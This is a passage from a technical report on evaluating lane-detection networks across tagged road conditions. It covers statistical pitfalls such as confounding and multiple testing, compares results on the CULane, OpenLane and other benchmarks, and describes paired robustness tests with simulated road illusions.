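If the two versions' results differ on a quarter of the segments, a team needs about 41 segments to detect a 20-point fall and about 780 to detect a 5-point fall. The team should decide in advance how large a fall it will accept at splits, and approve the new version only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Under this rule, testing too few segments delays the release instead of leading the team to approve a bad version.

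The interval treats both networks as fixed. Retraining the new version from a different random start might change the result at splits, and only repeated training can show whether it does.

### Tags that travel together

Comparing scores between tags is harder than comparing versions, because the segments differ in more than the tag. Suppose a network has the following recall:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
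| **Day** | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| **Night** | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Rain lowers recall by two points, both by day and by night. But suppose the team recorded most of its rain in the evening, so that 70% of the rainy data and only 10% of the dry data come from night. The scores by weather are then:

- rain = 0.30 × 0.84 + 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.686
- dry = 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.838

Rain appears to lower the score by 15 points, but 13 of those points are due to darkness. A team that acted on the 15-point drop would collect more rain data when it needs more night data.

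If the shares were swapped, with 10% of the rainy data and 70% of the dry data from night, rain would appear to raise recall by 11 points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) attributes such reversals to an uneven mix of a third factor, as here, to an effect that really differs between groups, or to both.

Real scenes that share a tag can differ from other scenes in several ways at once. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset, scored three object detection methods on night data. A lidar method scored 36% lower than on the whole validation set, and two camera methods scored 55% and 58% lower. The paper also notes that the night scenes had very few objects, and that people find it harder to label objects they can barely see. Some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to how well the methods detect objects in the dark.

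The simplest remedy is stratification, or reporting the four cells separately, as in the table above. If the team wants a single number for the effect of rain, it can weight day and night the same way in the rain and dry scores. With 70% of the weight on night, dry recall is 0.706, and the gap between dry and rain is the correct two points. Any shared weighting gives the same gap in this example because rain has the same effect by day and by night. If the effect differed, the gap would depend on the weighting, and the team would need to use the mix of day and night in the vehicle's real driving to make a claim about risk.

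Matching makes the comparison fair before scoring by pairing each rainy segment with a dry one from the same road and time of day. The Croatian study drove the same 120.8 km on a dry, clear night and again the next day. It matched the readings by satellite position and left out stretches with street lighting or without edge lines. The camera reported high confidence slightly more often at night, but it detected the middle line almost 16% further ahead by day. Road geometry and worn paint can't explain these differences, because they were the same on both drives. Matching requires the team to drop every segment without a partner, so the result applies only to the roads and conditions in the matched pairs.

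Regression can adjust for several tags at once. With "rain" and "night" set to 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, the table corresponds to:

recall = 0.86 − 0.02 × rain − 0.22 × night + 0 × rain × night

The last term is the interaction, the extra effect of having both tags. Here it is zero. If recall on rainy nights were 0.40 instead of 0.62, the interaction would be −0.22, and a regression without that term would wrongly spread the loss over all rainy data and all night data.

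Adjusting scores cannot separate the effects of tags that always occur together. If all the rain was at night, the data cannot show how rain affects scores by day. Wrong tags also distort adjusted scores.

An adjusted gap close to zero also does not show that a model performs well. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied scores for different groups of people. They propose reweighting the whole test set until it matches a group on some third factor, then comparing the group's score with the reweighted one. But they warn that a very poor model can pass this check as easily as a good one. For example, a lane network that detects no lanes at night, wet or dry, would show no effect of rain at night. Pfohl and colleagues also show that even the best possible model will generally score differently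 on different groups, because some contain harder cases. Likewise, snow that covers the lane paint will lower any camera-based network's score, and that alone does not mean the network was badly trained. The raw score still matters for safety, because the car has to drive in those conditions.

### When a combination needs its own score

Thirty tags make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which is too many for a team to test, and most of these combinations would have hardly any data. In a test set of 10,000 segments with rain in 10%, night in 20% and splits in 5%, only about ten segments would have all three tags if the tags occurred independently. If each of those segments had one exit lane and recall were 0.50, the 95% margin of error would be about ±31 percentage points.

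Physical reasoning can help decide which combinations need their own score. Lane paint is visible at night because glass beads in it send headlight beams back toward the car. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explains that a layer of water bends the light differently, so that conventional markings send much of it away from the camera. Contrast then falls, especially at the longer distances where a car needs to see a split. Performance on "wet, night and split" is therefore likely to be worse than the three separate scores suggest, and a failure there could be serious. That combination deserves its own score, even if the team has to record more of it. "Rain and bridge" may not need one unless the data show an interaction.

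*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate scores for combinations of attributes that have few examples. In its hospital data, a test set of 5,000 patients contained 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients. The method fits a regression with a term for each single attribute and one for each full combination, and a penalty shrinks the terms the data don't support. With no penalty, each combination keeps its raw score. As the penalty grows, the estimates move toward a common average. The method uses the penalty whose estimates best predict held-out data.

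The estimates were much more accurate than raw scores for groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should. Herlihy and colleagues also test whether interactions improve the fit. For road tags, this test would show whether wet nights are worse than the separate effects of rain and darkness, added together, would predict. For one measure, they conclude from the wide intervals that the sample was too small to show whether the groups differed.

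Shrinking the estimates can hide failures that matter for safety. If a network fails at all four wet night splits in the test set, the method may raise its estimated score for them toward its higher scores for rain, night and splits. The adjusted score may well be the best guess on average, but the team should still look at the four failures. The team could reasonably use the adjusted estimates to decide where to record more data, and the raw counts to decide whether to worry.

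### Thirty tags and a false alarm

Suppose a team tests 30 tags at the 5% level and the network is equally good on all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

On average, 1.5 tags will look weak by chance alone. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) measured the same problem in simulations that compared a computer model with observations separately in each part of its input range. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false alarm rose from 0.087 to 0.242 as the number of parts grew. A correction kept that chance between 0.038 and 0.060.

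The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 30 tags a p-value must be below 0.0017. Holm's version applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/29 to the next, 0.05/28 to the one after, and stops at the first p-value that fails. Both limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank / 30, and flags every tag up to that point. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends it when there are many tests and the aim is to report which ones stand out.

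Suppose the team compares its old and new models on 30 tags, and five tags show a fall with a p-value below 0.05.

| Tag | p-value | Bonferroni or Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn paint | 0.0004 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Merge | 0.0012 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Low sun ahead | 0.0030 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Tunnel | 0.0060 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Split | 0.021 | Not flagged | Not flagged |

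Recall fell by 20 points at splits, but none of the corrections flags that drop. A correction reduces false alarms but makes the team miss more real weaknesses. For a car, that is often worse, because a false alarm takes a few days to investigate, while a missed weakness at splits could put a car into a barrier. Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the better default for screening. The team should also name a few critical tags before it sees any results, and test those separately with a much smaller correction.

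The number of tests includes unreported ones. An engineer who tries three distance ranges with each of two definitions of "split" and reports the worst result has run six tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises fixing the measures and cutoffs in advance and reporting every configuration tried. *When the Score Becomes the Target* corrects for all the quantities in its original analysis, up to 42 at a time, including those omitted from its tables.

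The best way to settle a doubtful result is to test it on fresh data. If the team records 40 more exits and tests only splits, it is running one test, so another nine-to-one result would pass at the 5% level. *SubROC* (2025) presents a method that automatically searches one part of the data for groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, then tests their significance on another part. The two parts of a driving dataset should come from different drives and places, or the second will share chance patterns found in the first.

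Testing on new recordings also corrects the exaggeration that comes from singling out the lowest score. Suppose true recall is 0.80 on all 30 tags and each score has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the 30 scores will be about 0.70 on average. On new recordings, that tag will score about 0.80. If the team retrained the network in the meantime, it may credit the retraining with a gain of 0.10 that was due to chance.

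### When the network never fails

Some tagged tests end without a failure. If each run has a chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p still plausible at the 95% level, which is about 3/n when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

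A network that finds the exit lane at all 40 splits in a test could still fail at up to about 7% of splits. To show with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than one in 1,000 splits, the team needs about 3,000 passes through splits without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 passes, and two raise it to about 6,300. For 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after n passes without a failure is 4.6/n, so the team would need about 4,600 such passes.

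This calculation assumes independent passes, but repeated drives past the same exit are not fully independent. Suppose the team records 100 exits 30 times each with no failures, and the correlation between passes at the same exit is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.9, so the 3,000 passes are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The team would have to estimate the correlation from other data, because results with no failures have no variation.

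The rule applies to each tag separately. If only 60 of the 3,000 passes were in rain at night, the limit for rainy nights is 5%. Adding up such limits gives an overly pessimistic result, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, because the pessimism in each limit compounds. Ten tags with 300 clean passes each have limits of 1%, and averaging them gives 1%, although the 3,000 passes together support a limit of 0.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends a Bayesian calculation for this reason. It starts from a stated estimate of the failure rate, based on evidence such as earlier versions or similar exits, and updates it with the clean passes. The result is a full range of plausible rates that later calculations can use, though with few passes it will depend heavily on the starting estimate.

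## What tagged benchmarks have found on recorded roads

Most published lane-detection scores for individual road conditions come from two public benchmarks, CULane and OpenLane. CULane scores lane lines in the camera image, while OpenLane mostly scores them in three dimensions. Researchers have tested new models on both for years, so the results show which conditions have become easier for lane detectors.

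### CULane's nine categories

*Spatial As Deep* (2017) introduced CULane together with a lane detector called SCNN. The dataset has 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing, and 34,680 of them form the test set. Each test image belongs to exactly one of nine categories. One is "normal", and the other eight, which the paper calls challenging, make up 72.3% of the test set.

In "crowded" images, traffic hides some of the lines. "Dazzle" means glare, "no line" means the paint is missing or too faint to see, and "arrow" means the lanes have arrows painted in them. The table gives F1 scores for SCNN, CLRNet (2022) and a recent model from *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *GFSR* also lists the older models' scores.

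| Category | Share of test images | SCNN (2017) | CLRNet (2022) | GFSR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 90.6 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Crowded | 23.4% | 69.7 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Night | 20.3% | 66.1 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| No line | 11.7% | 43.4 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| Cross (false lines) | 9.0% | 1,990 | 1,155 | 880 |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 66.9 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Arrow | 2.6% | 84.1 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| Dazzle | 1.4% | 58.5 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
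| Curve | 1.2% | 64.4 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| All | 100% | 71.6 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

The "cross" category covers crossroads, where the annotators labelled no lanes. Recall is undefined without labelled lanes, so researchers count false lines instead. A detector that never draws anything at a crossroads gets a perfect result, so the count doesn't measure whether a network can find the lanes through a junction.

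These false lines also affect the overall score. CLRerNet, the closest earlier model to GFSR, predicted 1,161 of them, 281 more than GFSR. If the test set has about 100,000 labelled lines, or three per image, and the models predict nearly as many, the extra 281 lower CLRerNet's overall F1 by about 0.1 points. GFSR leads CLRerNet by 0.34 points, so about a third of that lead may come from images without lanes.

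### Which gaps have closed

Between 2017 and 2026, the gap in scores between normal and shadowed images fell from 23.7 points to 10.7. For dazzle it fell from 32.1 to 18.3, and for night from 24.5 to 17.7. The gap for missing lines is still 38.9 points, down from 47.2. Most of this progress came before 2022. Since CLRNet, scores for missing lines, dazzle, shadow and night have each risen by about one point, little more than the rise on normal images.

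*DiffusionLane* (2025) has a similar profile, with 81.3 overall, 74.8 in dazzle and 76.8 at night. It scores slightly lower than GFSR overall but slightly higher at night.

Part of the gap for missing lines may never close, because CULane's annotators drew lines from context where the paint was hidden or absent, and some of the errors may be disagreements over the labels. There still seems to be some room for improvement. *PoseDriver* (Borhani, Mordan and colleagues, 2026) represents each lane line as a chain of 24 points, much as other software represents a person as a set of joints. The model scored 58.3 on missing lines, about three points more than GFSR, but its overall score of 80.0 was lower than GFSR's.

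Measured progress on curves depends on how closely a predicted line must match the label. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, which allows a shift of about 10 pixels, GFSR scores 3.8 points lower on curves than overall. At 0.75, which allows about 4 pixels, GFSR scores 14.5 points lower on curves (50.5 against 65.0), and CLRerNet scores 37.1 on them. Recent models therefore find most lines on curves but often place them a few pixels off.

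### Small categories and mixed conditions

The gaps for night (7,029 test images) and missing lines (4,067) are far too large to be due to chance. Dazzle has only 486 images and curves have 422, so small differences between models in those categories could be due to chance. At three lines per image, dazzle has about 1,500 lines. Even if they were all independent, the 95% margin of error on a score of 76 would be about two points, which is more than the 1.6-point gain over CLRerNet that Wang, Ding and colleagues report in dazzle. A paired comparison might confirm the gain, but it would need the results for each image.

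The lines are also not independent. Wang, Ding and colleagues removed near-identical frames from CULane's training set, which left only 55,698 of the 88,880 images. If the test set is as repetitive, its 422 curve images contain considerably fewer separate examples.

Changing the network inside a method can also change its score on a small category by several points. GFSR's dazzle score ranges from 72.0 to 76.0 across six versions, while its overall score varies by less than one point. Replacing CLRerNet's small network (ResNet-18) with a much larger one (ResNet-101) raised its overall score by 0.5 points but lowered its dazzle score by 1.9.

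Even the same model's score can vary between papers. CLRerNet scores 74.7 on curves in the table by Wang, Ding and colleagues and 79.1 in the one by Borhani and colleagues. Its overall scores, 81.1 and 81.4, are much closer, so the two results probably come from different training runs or settings. GFSR's score on curves, 77.7, falls between CLRerNet's two.

The categories also mix conditions, because each image has only one tag. A night image may also show heavy traffic or worn paint, while a "normal" image should have none of these problems. The 17.7-point gap at night therefore includes the effects of other conditions besides darkness.

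CurveLanes shows that a weakness on curves can depend on the dataset. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) reports that over 90% of its 150,000 images contain curved lanes. The version of GFSR that scored 77.7 on CULane's curves scored 87.0 on CurveLanes after training on that dataset's 100,000 training images. A likely reason is that the training data included many more curves, although the roads, cameras and labels also differ. Recall was 83% and precision was 92%, so missed lines were a larger problem than false detections. CurveLanes also includes forks and roads with more than eight lanes, but Wang, Ding and colleagues give only one score for the whole dataset, so a failure at forks would be hard to see.

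### OpenLane's tags and scores

*PersFormer* (Chen, Sima and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenLane, a dataset built from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings from US cities. OpenLane has more than 880,000 labelled lane lines in 200,000 frames from 1,000 segments of about 20 seconds each. Researchers usually report results on the validation set of 202 segments.

Every segment has one tag each for weather, location and time of day. Chen and colleagues selected six groups of frames for evaluation: slopes ("up and down"), curves, extreme weather, night, intersections, and merges and splits. At a split, the annotators drew two lines from a shared starting point, a layout that earlier datasets usually left out.

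The table compares F1 scores for three-dimensional detection. The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the last three come from the papers that introduced those models, *ReManNet* (2026), *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) and *HSDF-Lane* (2026). Both *ReManNet* and *HSDF-Lane* list the scores shown for LATR and GLane3D.

| Model | All | Slopes | Curves | Extreme weather | Night | Intersections | Merges and splits |
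|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LaneNet (2019) | 44.1 | 40.8 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 41.7 |
| PersFormer (2022) | 50.5 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| LATR (2023) | 61.9 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 61.5 |
| GLane3D (2025) | 63.9 | 58.2 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| ReManNet (2026) | 65.7 | 63.2 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| SparseLaneSTP (2026) | 66.1 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
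| HSDF-Lane (2026) | 66.9 | 58.2 | 74.2 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 66.8 |

OpenLane also has scores for lines in the camera image. The scores for the first two models below are from Chen and colleagues, and the others are from Borhani and colleagues.

| Condition | LaneATT-M | CondLaneNet-L | CondLSTR-L | PoseDriver, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.0 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Slopes | 28.3 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 66.8 |
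| Curves | 27.4 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| Extreme weather | 34.7 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 63.9 |
| Night | 30.2 | 51.0 | 57.3 | 69.2 |
| Intersections | 17.0 | 55.7 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Merges and splits | 26.5 | 52.3 | 65.8 | 70.7 |

Scores in the two tables are not comparable, because the first set is based on distances in metres and the second on overlap in the image. PersFormer, which makes both kinds of prediction from the same images, scored 50.5 in three dimensions and 42.0 in the image. CULane's scores are on a third scale, because Borhani and colleagues used an overlap threshold of 0.3 for OpenLane, which allows a predicted lane to be shifted by about 16 pixels, compared with 10 for CULane.

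### A better overall score with a weaker tag

ReManNet scores 1.8 points higher than GLane3D overall, but 4.9 points lower at merges and splits and 3.2 points lower on curves. It scores at least five points higher in each of the other four groups. A team building a car that has to take exits might reasonably prefer GLane3D despite its lower overall score.

The smaller version of ReManNet was also weak at merges and splits, scoring 56.8 against 61.3 for the small version of GLane3D, although it led 63.5 to 61.5 overall. Since the weakness appeared in both versions, an unlucky training run is a less likely cause, but both comparisons use the same test roads.

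The network models the road as one smooth surface, and *ReManNet* suggests that complicated junctions between lanes may break this assumption. Image size is another possible cause. ReManNet uses images of 360 by 480 pixels, while HSDF-Lane uses 600 by 800. Two lines that leave the same point are harder to separate in a smaller image. Training both models at the same resolution would test this.

ReManNet scored 59.9 at merges and splits, up from 56.0 for the model it was built on. That gain of 3.9 points was much smaller than its overall gain of 8.2, so merges and splits became a new weak point.

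Other models also made uneven gains. HSDF-Lane scores three points more than GLane3D overall, but it is no better on slopes and slightly worse at night. In the second table, CondLSTR-L scores 13.5 points more than CondLaneNet-L at merges and splits, but less than half a point more on slopes and in extreme weather. The smallest PoseDriver model scores lower than CondLSTR-L overall (60.6 against 63.4) but higher at night (59.6 against 57.3).

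Some of these differences are probably due to chance. According to the appendix by Chen and colleagues, the validation set has 22 night segments, 18 rainy ones and three foggy ones. If F1 varied between segments with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin for the night score would be about six points, even though the segments contain thousands of frames. The margin on a paired difference between two models would be smaller. ReManNet's lead at night may therefore be real, but a difference of one or two points between the other recent models is weak evidence that one is better.

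In *HSDF-Lane*, a version that combines image features at several scales scored 0.6 points higher overall than the basic version and 2.2 points higher at night. The larger gain at night could be a real benefit in the dark or a chance result, because the night score comes from 22 short recordings.

A fair comparison also requires the same scoring method. *ReManNet* reports the highest F1 that the model reaches at any confidence cutoff. A paper that fixed the cutoff in advance would report slightly lower scores for equally good predictions.

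### Expected weaknesses that do not appear

Driverseat's developers had expected curves to be difficult but found little trouble close to the car. In OpenLane's three-dimensional results, every model in the table scores higher on curves than overall. PersFormer scored 50.7 at merges and splits, about the same as its overall score of 50.5. 3D-LaneNet scored 47.5 in extreme weather, 3.4 points above its overall score.

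3D-LaneNet's score in extreme weather does not show that rain helps it. If "extreme weather" means rain and fog, the score comes from 21 segments, which may have had simpler roads or less traffic. Most models also do worst at intersections, which lowers the overall score, so rainy segments with few intersections could score above average even if rain makes every road harder. Comparing rainy and dry segments on the same type of road would help, but the sample soon becomes too small. For example, if rain and night occurred independently, the validation set would have about two segments with both.

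The results at merges and splits cover every line in the selected frames, so they don't isolate performance on the line that branches off. They also combine merges with splits, although a lane ending and a lane beginning pose different problems for the car.

These scores are also weak evidence about highway exits. Only six of the 202 validation segments, about two minutes of driving, are tagged "highway". Most of the merges and splits are therefore probably on city and suburban streets, where cars drive more slowly and lanes often divide just before a junction.

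Intersections are the most consistent weakness. They had the lowest score of the six groups for every three-dimensional model in the table up to 2025, and for two of the four models in the second table. The gap between the intersection score and the overall score has narrowed from 10.5 points for PersFormer to 7.7 for HSDF-Lane and 5.5 for ReManNet. Heavy traffic, missing paint and disagreement over where lines should run through an intersection could all contribute, but OpenLane has no tags to separate these causes.

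### Curves and bad weather in a second dataset

*SparseLaneSTP* also reports results on its own dataset of 511,000 images from several countries, with 10% set aside for testing. Software created the labels by detecting lines close to the car and joining them along the car's path, which gives labels up to 250 metres ahead. The table shows how the paper's model and LATR scored on the eleven tagged groups.

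| Condition | LATR | SparseLaneSTP |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| Urban | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Rural | 66.3 | 72.2 |
| Sun | 66.5 | 70.6 |
| Night | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| Rain | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| Snow | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| Fog | 59.3 | 66.6 |
| Straight road | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Curves | 51.6 | 59.5 |
| Strong curves | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| All | 65.1 | 68.2 |

On this dataset, SparseLaneSTP scores 8.7 points lower on curves than overall, while on OpenLane it scored 6.9 points higher. Strong curves are by far the worst condition. LATR and PersFormer show the same reversal, so the cause must be the datasets and how they score curves. One likely reason is that OpenLane scores lines up to 100 metres ahead, while this evaluation reports errors out to 200 metres, where a small error in the estimated curvature moves a line a long way sideways. The curves in this dataset may also be sharper. Results for curves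 should therefore include the range and the curvature.

SparseLaneSTP's results in bad weather also differ between the two datasets. It uses information from the three previous frames, which should help when the current image is poor. Consistent with this, it beats LATR on its own dataset by about seven points in rain and fog but by only three overall. On OpenLane, however, its gain is three points in extreme weather and 4.2 overall. SparseLaneSTP's dataset is larger and may give a better estimate, but its rain and fog groups may also contain different roads from OpenLane's. In the paper, "snow" means snowy surroundings, whether or not snow is falling, which may be why the gain in that group is smaller.

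The automatic labels add some uncertainty. If snow hides a line even at close range, the labelling software may miss it, and a network that also misses the line won't get a lower score. People could check for this by labelling a sample of the snow and fog images by hand.

### Glare and darkness in images with poor exposure

In *RETR*, Dong, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added lane labels to real driving recordings and tagged them for exposure and road layout. They then trained and tested nine detectors, all of which did worst in overexposed images. LATR, which uses an ordinary camera, scored 72.3 in normal light, 60.7 in underexposed images and 49.0 in overexposed ones. At merges and splits it scored 70.7, slightly above its overall score of 69.2.

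"Overexposed" describes the image, not the cause, which could be low sun or the end of a tunnel. The real loss could be greater than 23 points, because the researchers removed very ambiguous lines from the labels. Detectors did not have to find a line that glare had made impossible to trace.

The team's detector adds an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel and works over a much wider range of light than an ordinary camera. It scored 72.1 in underexposed images and 59.6 in overexposed ones, both over ten points more than LATR. The gap between normal and underexposed images fell from 11.6 points to 5.3, but the gap for overexposed images fell only from 23.3 to 17.8, and glare remained the hardest condition. The detector's 66.7 on OpenLane is weaker evidence for the sensor, because the team had to simulate the event data from ordinary video.

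### What BDD100K adds

BDD100K has tags for weather, time of day and type of location, including snow and tunnels. Its main advantage for this kind of evaluation is the variety of its recordings. Chen and colleagues list 100,000 labelled frames, each from a different video, while OpenLane has about 200 frames per segment. A thousand night frames therefore come from a thousand recordings in BDD100K but could come from only five in OpenLane. Several videos may still show the same place, so a team would also need to check the locations.

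The lane labels are less suitable. Chen and colleagues list BDD100K as not identifying each lane line separately, which makes it harder to count the lines a model has missed. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a review of driving datasets, points out errors in a sample of the labels. Some lines diverge from the true lane boundary or lie where there is no visible marking, and some have the wrong direction. The review also finds faults in the labels of OpenLane-V, a video version of OpenLane.

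The review's examples show that labeling errors exist, but there are too few to show how common the errors are. Errors would matter most if they were concentrated under one tag. If annotators misplaced 10% of lines at night and 2% by day, even a perfect detector would seem to do worse at night. Checking a random sample of labels under each tag would reveal such a difference.

### Conditions with few or no tags

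The next table shows which conditions a team could score using the existing tags in CULane's test set and OpenLane's validation set.

| Condition | CULane | OpenLane |
|---|---|---|
| Merge or split | No tag | One tag for both |
| Highway | No tag | 6 segments |
| Bridge | No tag | No tag |
| Shadow | 930 images | No tag |
| Glare | 486 images | No tag |
| Rain | No tag | 18 segments |
| Fog | No tag | 3 segments |
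| Snow | No tag | No tag |
| Missing or worn lines | 4,067 images | No tag |
| Change of pavement | No tag | No tag |

Bridges have no tag in either benchmark, in the eleven groups of *SparseLaneSTP* or in the recordings that Dong and colleagues labelled. Some of CULane's shadow images may have been taken under bridges, but the tag does not distinguish a bridge's shadow from a tree's. A bridge casts one broad, dark band with sharp edges, while a tree leaves scattered patches of light that a network could mistake for paint. A network could therefore score well on "shadow" and still fail under bridges.

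Pavement changes are also missing, although they were among the hardest conditions for the network in the Driverseat evaluation. *HG-Lane* (2026) adds the snow, rain and fog that CULane lacks, but its images are generated, so they test a model on artificial weather. A team that wants to test on bridges, pavement changes or highway exits would have to tag existing recordings itself or collect new ones.

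## Changing one condition at a time

Public benchmarks rarely show the same road with and without glare, so a lower score in glare may partly reflect busier roads or worn paint. A paired test removes this problem by keeping the road, camera and traffic fixed and changing one condition:

effect of the condition = average over scenes of (score with it − score without it)

The lanes stay in the same place, so both versions can use the same labels. The study from Zagreb and Graz used pairs of real drives, but a team can't arrange a low sun at every exit it wants to test, so it usually has to create the condition. There are four common ways to do this.

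| Method | What the team changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Light, weather or road surface in a 3D model | Exact control, and the car can react | Images and vehicle may not behave like real ones |
| Corruption of recordings | Pixels or lidar points | Real roads and labels | The effect may be crude |
| Generated images | An AI model redraws a recorded frame | Varied weather that looks realistic | The model may make lines too clear or move them |
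| Test track | Real water or lamps | Real sensors and physics | Few road layouts, uneven conditions |

### Shadows, tyre marks and other false lines

Some things on a road look like lane lines without making the image any less clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested 14 kinds of misleading road appearance in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator:

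- **Road damage:** cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails
- **Traffic in the way:** pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles
- **Shadows:** from streetlights, fences, rails and overhead wires
- **Reflections:** from sunlight, streetlights and vehicles

The LanEvil++ benchmark has 94 editable scenes and five levels of severity. Each kind of illusion has an unaltered scene and one to ten altered versions. The researchers trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested them on 50,292 other images, about 36,000 of which contain an illusion. The table shows the average fall in score across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

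| Illusion | Fall in accuracy | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Traffic in the way | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.9 |
| Reported average | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Shadows lowered accuracy the most, but reflections lowered F1 slightly more than shadows did. Nearly half of the altered images show reflections, so reflections weigh heavily in the averages. If each group had equal weight, F1 would fall by an average of 9.3 points.

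Severity matters even more. The mildest illusions lowered accuracy by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94, while the most severe lowered them by 19.07 and 33.89. With equal numbers of images at each of the five levels, accuracy would fall by an average of at least 5.8 points, assuming the three middle levels do at least as much harm as the mildest. The reported average of 5.27 must therefore come mostly from mild cases, so a team should report each level separately.

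Which detector looks more robust can depend on whether the loss in F1 is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. GANet lost the most points, falling from 83.3 to 68.6 (14.6 points, or 18%). SCNN fell from 49.2 to 37.7, which is fewer points (11.5) but a larger percentage (23%).

Zhang and colleagues also ran a pilot that combined illusions in pairs, with 100 images for each pair. GANet's accuracy fell by 8.9 points on average, compared with about 7.5 for single illusions. Shadows with traffic lowered it by 9.4 points, slightly less than shadows alone did in the main test. Adding traffic is unlikely to have helped GANet, so the difference probably comes from the choice of scenes. The pilot is too small to show how the effects combine.

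*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of this benchmark, had the same 14 kinds of illusion and 94 scenes. It reported that accuracy fell by an average of 5.37 points and F1 by 10.70. Without LaneFormer and CLRNet, the 2026 results have exactly the same averages, so the newer paper extends the earlier experiment and doesn't independently confirm it.

The 2026 version adds four vision-language driving models, which answered questions about short video clips. ChatGPT graded the answers, and the illusions lowered the grades by 2.03 points on average. Traffic in the way lowered them most, by more than three points, while shadows lowered them by only 0.56. These smaller drops do not show that the models perceive lanes more reliably, because a model can describe a road correctly without placing a lane line to within 20 pixels.

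Zhang and colleagues also propose a training remedy. It takes images on which a detector does worse than average, finds areas where the network's attention does not match the labelled lanes, and pastes those areas into other training images. On LaneATT and UFLD, the remedy raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average, compared with 1.24 for other common methods. Combined with a learned text prefix that directs attention to the road, it raised the grades of vision-language models by 3.82 points.

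### From wrong lines to wrong steering

Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests of OpenPilot in eight of their scenes, two from each group, starting 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. They counted a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road-damage test, the deviation exceeded this limit in 92% of frames, and in one scene with tyre marks the car hit a wall. Road damage had the smallest effect on the lane scores, so a small average drop in score can include a few scenes that are dangerous to drive.

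Their test of LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, gives a clearer comparison because it includes a baseline. The failure rate was 11.25% without illusions and 77.5% with them.

The team's physical trials used small robots on a tabletop road. One robot, steering by LaneATT at 0.2 metres per second, completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, which used a vision-language model, completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them. Real cameras and real shadows can therefore produce the same kind of failure, but a robot that updates its steering every half-second provides little evidence about a car on a motorway.

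Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, apply the paired method to whole routes. They built 100 pairs in CARLA, with the same location and traffic in both routes of a pair. The second route adds one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, from 17 new classes of scenario. *BLUE* (2026), which describes the same benchmark, gives the formula for the relative change in a score:

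change = 100 × (changed route − ordinary route) / ordinary route

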